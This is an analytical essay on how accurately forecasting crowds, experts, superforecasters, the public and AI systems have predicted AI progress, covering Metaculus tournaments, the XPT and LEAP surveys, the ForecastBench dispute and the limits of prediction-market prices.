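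The difficulty of forecasting AI may not fully explain the gap between 0.701 and 2.17. A score of zero is easy to beat if the question writer chose a range much wider than anyone considers plausible, so average scores on different sets of questions aren't strictly comparable. Prieto suggests that the tournament's questions were harder than usual or attracted less careful work. In an earlier series of AI questions on Metaculus, a group of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766, but only 11 of those questions asked for a number and had resolved.

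Over the whole tournament, Prieto found no bias towards faster or slower progress. The picture changed when he separated the questions by type:

| Type of question | What the crowd expected |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too little progress |
| Computing power | Too much |
| Number of research papers | Too much |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | Slightly too much, but possibly by chance |

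The crowd's forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, and it seemed unbiased overall only because its errors on other questions offset them. Prieto doubts that all the other questions are relevant to AI progress. Some were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of new papers over six months, which may depend mainly on when conferences take place.

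When the crowd expected too much, it was often wrong by a wide margin. Outcomes fell below the 10th percentile of its forecasts more often than between the 10th and 50th percentiles, although calibrated forecasts would put four times as many in the second range as in the first. The crowd was similarly overconfident on an older set of Metaculus questions. By July 2021, 16 questions asking for an AI-related number had resolved. Developments were faster or less safe than the crowd expected on eight of them, and slower or safer on the other eight. Only two outcomes fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, compared with about eight if the crowd had been well calibrated.

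The tournament also gives a rough check on the effect of crowd size. Between 25 and 100 people forecast each question, and Prieto found no relationship between their number and the score. If errors were independent, going from 25 to 100 people would halve the crowd's typical error. With a correlation of 0.3 and *s* = 10, it would fall only from 5.7 to 5.5, a change too small to detect with 69 questions. Prieto explains the result by saying that crowds of this size are already past the point where more people make much difference, and he mentions that Manifold sees little improvement in calibration beyond 15 traders. However, the questions with the most forecasters may have been harder or easier than the others, so the result is only weak evidence of shared error.

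### Whether 0.207 is close to chance

In March 2023, an analysis of some of Metaculus's AI questions put the crowd's Brier score at 0.237, close to the 0.25 for always answering 50%, and called its performance "near chance". Metaculus replied that these questions were a small subset, and scored all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and all 88 that asked for a number or date. For the number and date questions, it used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question of the form "Will the outcome be below x?"

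| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge (50%, or an even spread) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus argued that the crowd's score of 0.207 is much better than chance, since random probabilities would average 0.33. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207, on average, on questions where the true probability is between about 30% and 70%, so a mediocre score can mean that the questions were hard. Metaculus also ran simulations in which every event had exactly the probability that the crowd gave it, and the crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of them.

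This is a good answer to the claim that the crowd did no better than a coin. But 50% is a weak standard, because most forecasting questions resolve No. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve Yes. If the AI questions resolved Yes at the same rate, someone who answered 30% to all of them without reading them would have had an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the crowd's 0.207 is hardly better.

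The comparison is slightly unfair to the crowd, since nobody knew in advance exactly how many events would happen, and the rate for AI questions may have been different. Still, "near chance" is a reasonable description if chance means knowing only how often questions of this kind resolve Yes. The weighted forecast, at 0.182, was clearly better than this baseline too.

The simulation shows that the crowd's results are compatible with perfect calibration, but with only 64 questions, they are also compatible with a fair amount of miscalibration. Metaculus also assumed that the questions resolved independently. If several depended on the same advances, luck could have moved the score further in either direction than the simulation implies.

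The crowd did better on the other 88 questions, where its CRPS was a little over half that of an even spread. The weighted forecast was slightly worse here than the simple median. Metaculus produces the weighted forecast by giving more weight to people with good records and then extremising the result, or moving it further from the middle. Extremising makes sense if forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, because their average is then more cautious than someone with all the evidence would be. If they all rely on the same evidence, it only adds confidence. In the discussion below the analysis, a Metaculus researcher said that the crowd had already been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and that extremising had made this worse.

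The crowd was also less accurate on AI than on other subjects. In the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, one participant found a Brier score of 0.126 for the whole site up to March 2023. This figure, like the 0.207, averages the forecasts over each question's life. The score for final forecasts alone was 0.092, because many questions become easy shortly before they resolve. Newer figures don't show whether the gap has closed. The crowd scored 0.084 on Spiro's 568 questions, which resolved between 2019 and 2025, but those questions cover all subjects.

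### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A more recent record comes from a survey by the website AI Digest. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
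|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
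| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some starting values changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The respondents weren't typical of the public. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and X, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. People who follow the same newsletter are also likely to rely on some of the same sources.

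The crowd did well on benchmarks. Two of its five median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. But models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the five results aren't independent. The match on RE-Bench is also less precise than it looks, because the outcome is one model's result on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The match on FrontierMath depends on a version of the test in which Epoch later found many errors.

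Revenue is the clearest case of an error that a larger crowd could not have fixed. All respondents saw the same starting figure of $4.7 billion, but its OpenAI component dated from August 2024. Epoch later put the three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. If respondents had applied the same growth to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from expecting too little growth. Many who explained their answers assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

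Many of the respondents who explained their low Cybench forecasts also gave the same reason. They thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skills.

Respondents did less well at forecasting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The sample is tiny, and a single company decided all three outcomes.

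Individual forecasters made some of the same errors. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, published the results of one respondent, whose forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Averaging this revenue forecast with the others couldn't help much, because they were also too low. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. The survey's respondents were wrong in the same direction, so agreement between the two groups would have been poor evidence that either was right.

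AI Digest has since produced another survey with the AI Futures Project, which describes it in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Nobody can fully score the forecasts until 2026 ends.

### Dates that are too far away to check

A forecast for the end of the year can be scored within months. Forecasts of when larger milestones will happen are much harder to check, and looking at the ones that have already resolved can be misleading.

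Suppose a perfectly calibrated crowd forecasts the dates of 100 milestones, giving each a 10% chance of happening within two years and a 50% chance within ten. After two years, about ten have happened, all of them long before the crowd's median date. Someone who looked only at resolved questions would wrongly conclude that AI was advancing much faster than the crowd had expected.

By July 2021, Metaculus had 41 questions that asked for the date of some development in AI, and seven had resolved. Six of those resolved earlier than the crowd expected, including five that resolved before the date by which the crowd had given only a 25% chance of the development happening. This looks like strong evidence that forecasters had underestimated AI.

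The proper check includes the questions that hadn't resolved. For each of the 41, the crowd's forecast implied a probability that the event would have happened by July 2021:

| Implied chance of happening by July 2021 | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The crowd gave 11 of the questions a chance of at least 25%. Even at the lowest probability in each range, about 5.75 of those events should have happened (4 × 25% + 2 × 50% + 5 × 75%), but only four did. Three of the other 30 events happened, which is compatible with almost any average probability below 25%. So if the crowd was wrong at all, it had expected progress to be faster than it was, the opposite of what the resolved questions suggested.

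This evidence is weak too. Commenters on one question suggested that it should already have resolved, and counting it would almost remove the difference. Other outcomes were missing because nobody had processed them. One person who wrote many AI questions on Metaculus said he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but 18 months later he had not.

Evidence from other fields gives little reason to trust AI forecasts made decades ahead. Sempere quotes Tetlock's 2015 statement that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. He also cites a later study in which experts forecast slowly changing features of world politics 25 years ahead and achieved a good Brier score of 0.07. But a good score is easier to get when most things stay the same, and few people expect AI to change slowly.

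### How many questions it takes

Even with short deadlines, calibration takes a lot of questions to check. Suppose a forecaster has given many events a 10% chance, and we want to know whether such events really happen 10% of the time or whether the true figure is 20%. We accept a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster, and want an 80% chance of catching one whose events happen twice as often as stated. The usual approximation for the number of independent questions is

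*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With 70 questions, we expect seven events if the forecaster is calibrated and 14 if the true rate is 20%. A sensible rule is to doubt the forecaster if 12 or more events happen. An exact calculation gives this rule a 4% risk of doubting a calibrated forecaster and a 77% chance of detecting a true rate of 20%.

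Metaculus's 2023 analysis had only 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, with forecasts across all probabilities. Far fewer must have had forecasts near 10%. Detecting smaller errors takes even more questions. By the same formula, telling 10% from 15% takes about 250.

These numbers also assume that the questions are independent, which questions about AI in the same year are not. The arithmetic of shared error applies to questions just as it does to people. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth only

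*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 70 questions are worth about 16. No number of questions from the same period could be worth more than 20, so the test would need several periods.

Metaculus data from July 2021 include 41 resolved questions about whether some development would occur by a deadline, usually within a few months. The crowd's median forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. That seems to show that the crowd expected too many, but the result would be much less surprising if one slow year held back many of the developments at once.

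### A proposal for shorter milestones

Sarma and colleagues want to build a longer record through frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. The organisers would track each participant's accuracy and use standard question formats to make results comparable across tournaments. They would also look for early indicators of later AI capabilities. People with good records could then get more weight in forecasts about AGI, which nobody can score yet. Sarma and colleagues model their proposal on the IARPA tournament, from which most superforecasters come.

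Prieto found that forecasts in the AI Progress Tournament made about two years before the outcome scored no worse than those made less than a year before. This offers some support for the proposed range of deadlines, because questions at the longer end may be about as predictable as those at the shorter end, and they cover larger changes.

Weighting long-term forecasts by short-term accuracy is weakest where it extrapolates from two years to twenty. Sempere calls such weighting a "Faustian bargain" because people who are good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to AGI, and say that how to convert it into weights for AGI forecasts remains an open problem. Their proposal still improves on equal weighting if short-term skill carries over even slightly,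 but it could make the pooled forecast worse if the best short-term forecasters have learned to expect little change.

The test described above would also take years. Suppose the organisers hold a round of 100 questions every six months, and a participant gives a probability of about 10% on 20 of them. With a correlation of 0.05 within a round, those 20 questions give about as much information as ten independent ones. The test would then take seven rounds, or three and a half years, even if the rounds were independent. Participants would have to stay for all seven, which is a lot to ask of hobbyists.

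## How the public compares with experts and superforecasters on AI

Few researchers have asked the public, experts and superforecasters the same questions about AI and then waited long enough to score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Many of the tournament's questions, such as those on AGI and extinction, will take decades to resolve, but participants also made forecasts for the following few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including some on AI, climate technology and weapons.

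### The tournament's short-term forecasts

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes a tournament with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in the subjects it covered. They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. FRI also surveyed educated members of the public.

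The public's forecasts were much less accurate than those of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the public's scores 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which means about 97 out of 100 participants would have beaten a typical member of the public. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

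Earlier research on other subjects also found a large gap between superforecasters and less practised people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study, led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

But the tournament participants had four months to read, argue and revise their forecasts, while the public filled in a survey. In that same survey, the public's extinction estimates changed greatly with the wording, so many respondents may not have had settled views. Some of the gap between the groups probably reflects effort rather than knowledge. This matters for judging how well the public could forecast, but less for deciding whether to trust an ordinary survey, where most respondents also spend little time on each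 answer.

It is also unclear whether the gap holds for AI. At least four of the 38 questions were about AI, but FRI's summary doesn't give the exact number or the public's score on those questions alone. The public might have done relatively better on them, because they were among the questions where experts and superforecasters did worst.

### Four results that almost nobody expected

Three of the four were benchmark scores. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of academic questions, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. FRI gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

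| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, someone who knew nothing about AI would have beaten both groups' Brier scores on all four by answering 50% to each.

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and their log score is ln 0.023, or −3.77. The table compares these scores with the experts' and shows what both groups would have scored if no AI system had reached the gold standard in time.

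| Forecast | Brier, gold | Log, gold | Brier, no gold | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 | 0.007 | −0.09 |

Experts gave the Olympiad outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Both groups were badly wrong, and their Brier scores are almost equally poor. The log score better reflects that the experts' probability was nearly four times as high. To catch up with the experts under the log score, the superforecasters would have needed about 20 similar questions on which both groups gave the same forecasts as before and the event did not happen.

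The participants expected far more progress on climate technology than occurred, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

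In all six of these cases, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, which may help explain why the two groups' overall scores were nearly the same. The experts' better results on AI are therefore only limited evidence of special insight, since people who study a technology may simply tend to expect a lot from it.

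### Simple rules, medians and long-term views

Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. FRI explains that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change is hard to beat on such questions, but it must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot. The result is therefore a warning about forecasting in general and not a reason to expect AI to stop improving.

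Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat assuming no change, but no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The improvement from pooling was more than half the size of the gap between the public and the participants, so comparing individual members of the public with individual experts may understate what a public crowd could do. The crowd's gain would depend on how much its members' mistakes differ.

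FRI also checked whether the most accurate participants on short-term questions held different views about catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-term accuracy is therefore weak evidence for either the experts' fears about AI or the superforecasters' relative calm. The public's poor score is equally weak evidence against its views on distant risks.

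Discussion did not settle the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither experts nor superforecasters changed the other group's views much during the four-month tournament, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. On the question of when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the spread of superforecasters' estimates shrank by 42%, while the experts' spread tripled, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The superforecasters may have converged because they found the best evidence or because they influenced one another. Very few experts answered this question, so a couple of them changing their minds could have caused much of the increase in their spread.

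### An earlier contest between two crowds

Forecasters had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in an earlier contest on future benchmark scores, which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that the result on the MATH benchmark was in the far right tail of the forecasts, meaning that forecasters had thought such a high score very unlikely.

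Forecasters on Hypermind, a commercial forecasting platform, were less well calibrated than the Metaculus crowd. Neither group was a sample of the general public. The comparison suggests that the choice of crowd matters even among regular forecasters, perhaps because Metaculus attracts many people interested in AI. But the contest covered only a few benchmarks, all dependent on the same wave of progress, so a crowd that expected faster progress for any reason, good or bad, would have looked better calibrated.

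### What the groups expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel allows a more recent comparison. In its survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked how high METR's 80% time horizon would get by the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours. The table also shows how quickly the time horizon would have to double to match each group's answers. These calculations start from 1.5 hours on 20 April and assume that the time horizon reaches eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

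| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Median date for eight hours | Doubling time for rest of 2026 | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 1.3 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 2.8 years |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7.4 years |

The groups' forecasts for 2026 hardly differed. During the survey, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median but slightly below the other two groups' medians. Unless METR revises that result, the public's median was too low before the survey closed.

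The forecasts for eight hours are much further apart. All three groups seem to expect progress to slow sharply after 2026, and the public's medians imply that it almost stops. Getting from 3 hours to 8 takes only about 1.4 doublings, but the public expects this to take more than ten years, after one doubling in eight months. If the time horizon doubled just once a year from May 2026, it would reach eight hours around September 2027, earlier than any of the three medians.

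Limits on money or computing power could slow progress, or METR could fail to publish a usable number, but these reasons would have to be very strong to support a forecast of 2037. A simpler explanation is that most members of the public don't check whether their forecast for December fits with their forecast for the distant future. "Eight hours" may sound like a whole working day, and so like a distant goal, even to someone who has just said that AI will manage three hours by Christmas. The medians could also come from different people, which would make the inconsistency look worse than it is.

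An earlier LEAP survey put the groups in the same order. Respondents forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Some superforecasters gave an early date because they thought the test favoured AI, so they didn't necessarily expect AI to be the better forecaster by then.

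### Agreement about the economy

The public sometimes expects change as fast as experts do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compared the public with academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers and highly accurate forecasters. The median respondent in each of the five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US economic growth of 2.5%. Governments and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

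All five groups also expected small declines in the share of adults who work or look for work, in line with what the ageing population would cause anyway. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them, so knowing which group someone belongs to does little to predict their forecast.

A forecast of 2.5% growth does not show that the public understands AI's economic effects as well as economists do, because someone could arrive at it by adding a little to a familiar number. The economists' answers also depended heavily on how far AI progresses. Under a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55%. They disagreed much more about this scenario than about the economy overall. A better test of the public's understanding would be whether its answers change sensibly between scenarios.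 Nobody can yet score either group's forecasts against the outcome.

The groups disagreed about policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three kinds of measure. The groups' median growth forecasts were the same, so they probably disagreed more because of what they want from government, or what they think such programmes would do, than because of different growth expectations.

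### AI systems join the comparison

AI systems have overtaken samples of the public at general forecasting. When Karger and colleagues introduced ForecastBench in 2024, they gave 200 of its questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The public's median forecast came second on the leaderboard, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every language model. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

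One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought it was unfair to compare a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. An individual superforecaster would usually do worse than that median. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether AI can replace one person, but someone who can afford a team will want to know whether AI can replace the team.

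The Metaculus crowd is harder to beat than a public sample. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass its crowd by April 2026 and its Pro Forecasters, a selected group with excellent records, by the middle of 2027. In May, models were close to the crowd's accuracy but still behind the Pros. Metaculus had also compared a team of the best bots with a team of Pros in four quarterly tournaments, which *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises. A score below zero means that the bots did worse:

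| Quarter | Bots' score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The Pros beat the bots every time, though the result for late 2024 could be chance. The bots did not narrow the gap over the year, even though the underlying models improved. This may be chance, since the intervals are wide and overlap, but the Pros may also have been improving. People can use language models too, and in one experiment with 991 participants, help from GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

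These tournaments ended before the current generation of models existed. The seasonal Metaculus Cup, open to humans and machines, is more recent. In the summer 2025 Cup, a bot run by Metaculus came 37th out of 551. A year later, Hindustan Times reports, AI systems finished first, second and fifth, the first time an AI had won the Cup.

Winning the Cup takes persistence as well as accuracy. Only 51 entrants in summer 2025 forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and all 36 who beat the Metaculus bot were among them. The bot's ability to keep up with every question is an advantage in such a contest, but it would also be an advantage in many real jobs.

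Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such tournament successes "exhibition results" and says they don't prove that AI systems match human forecasters. This caution is somewhat more credible because the author has a commercial reason to claim more. The author does think AI is now close, but believed a year earlier that it was not. A model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board.

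### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a stronger claim. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. FRI estimated the chance of a gap as large as the one observed between each system and the superforecasters if the two were equally accurate. This was 41% for Cassi's system, about 15% for two from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. So the data can't distinguish these systems from superforecasters, but that doesn't show they are equally good.

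Half of the questions on ForecastBench are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. Computers have an advantage on these because they can quickly look up a long history of values. The other half are "market questions" from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and one other platform. FRI considers these a better test of human-like judgement, because many are about one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

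Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and have not competed since. They worked largely alone, although research from the IARPA tournament found that teams do better. FRI has to use a statistical adjustment to compare their old answers with AI forecasts on newer questions. FRI acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

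Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions need much judgement. One is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it may have mostly copied them.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as evidence that superforecasters add something. In the test, an AI system did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's was briefly below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast is little evidence that such confidence was justified, and their log score would have been infinitely bad if the Federal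 Reserve had not cut rates.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how much forecasters on ForecastBench add to the market price, using more than 423,000 forecasts. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's own baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
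| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply copied the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did barely better than answering 50% to every question when they weren't given the price, and worse than simply copying the price when they were. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

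Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. Both had access to that price, and some superforecasters mentioned it in their explanations. On the 57 questions that had resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market (lower is better). That is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for their advantage runs from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's estimated advantage over the market was 0.022, far too close to the superforecasters' 0.017 to establish which is better.

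The published scores can also change when the forecasts do not. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) cited an index of 80.3 for superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the best AI. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts, because the index depends on the difficulty of the whole set of market questions and the set had become harder. This rescaling affects everyone, so it doesn't explain why Cassi's newer system overtook the superforecasters.

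FRI's conclusion that AI and superforecasters are probably at parity is reasonable for ForecastBench as it stood in July, and FRI listed most of the weaknesses itself. The objections are stronger against the broader claim that AI now equals superforecasters working at their best. A new round would remove the problem of the two-year-old answers, but it would show how each side does without a market price only if FRI also withheld the price from some forecasters.

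### Whether better forecasters are better at forecasting AI

ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup cover many subjects, so success there doesn't show who forecasts AI best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that AI progress is an exception to the usual rules of forecasting, and that the best humans and the best AI systems have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, these forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct and counts as a solution by AI, that forecast will receive a Brier score of 0.90.

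One possible explanation is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and then adjust a little. This works well for elections and interest rates. In AI, people may have done better by trusting a broad theory, such as the idea that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. If so, the habits that made superforecasters successful elsewhere would put them at a disadvantage on AI, as they would any AI systems that learned the same habits.

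Some experts reply that the missed forecasts may not need explaining. Advances in AI tend to come together, so several misses may really be one mistake. If the tournament's four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. For the experts, the range is 0.2% to 8.6%, and an outcome with an 8.6% chance can happen even if the forecaster made no mistake.

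This defence works well for the forecasts from 2022 but is weaker for later ones, because forecasters who had seen the early misses could have raised their estimates. Asking AI models to raise theirs doesn't seem to help much. Researchers at FRI told Astral Codex Ten that a model instructed to assume fast AI progress raises all its AI forecasts without working out what that progress would mean for each question.

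Raising every forecast can also make some of them less accurate. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected too high a score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. Epoch AI explains that they had sensible reasons, since laboratories train their models specifically to do well on this test and scores on many benchmarks had risen quickly once they began to improve. Epoch's reviewer agreed with those arguments and was still slightly puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%.

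## What a market price says about AI

Someone who noticed that forecasters kept underestimating AI could have made money in a prediction market. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if a model reaches a certain benchmark score by December. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract, so she keeps buying until the price gets close to 50 cents. If she is wrong, she has less money to trade with next time.

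Trading corrects errors in a market price only if someone knows more than the price already reflects and finds it worth the trouble to act on that knowledge. One Polymarket contract from April 2026 about the best AI model had a total volume of $1,182, so a trader who spotted even a large error could probably have made no more than a few hundred dollars.

Prices in larger markets have sometimes reflected facts that nobody had published. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who proposed in January 2023 using interest rates to forecast AI, give two examples. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, share prices seem to have pointed to the firm responsible before any definitive information was public. In 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. Such examples are easy to select in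 hindsight, but they show that trading can bring out unpublished information when many investors have a lot at stake.

### A contract that pays in six years

Traders also need to be paid soon enough. Suppose a "no" contract pays $1 if AGI does not arrive within six years, and a trader can safely earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in six years is worth 1/1.04⁶, or 79 cents, today. If she thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by then, she will pay at most 95% of 79 cents, or 75 cents, for the contract.

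The price of "yes" can therefore stay near 25 cents, five times her estimate, and no one who shares her view would gain by correcting it. She won't buy "yes" at that price either, since it is worth only 4 cents to her. The table shows how the range of prices at which she has no reason to trade widens as the wait gets longer.

| Time until the contract pays | Most she will pay for "no" | "Yes" prices at which she won't trade |
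|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93 cents | 5 to 7 cents |
| 1 year | 91 cents | 5 to 9 cents |
| 3 years | 84 cents | 4 to 16 cents |
| 6 years | 75 cents | 4 to 25 cents |
| 10 years | 64 cents | 3 to 36 cents |

She could sell before the six years are over, but this helps only if other traders come to agree with her. If nobody changes their mind, "no" will rise from 75 to 78 cents in a year, the same 4% return she could have earned elsewhere. "Yes" will fall from 25 to 22 cents, and an observer might think that traders had become more sceptical about AGI, even though the price changed only because a year had passed.

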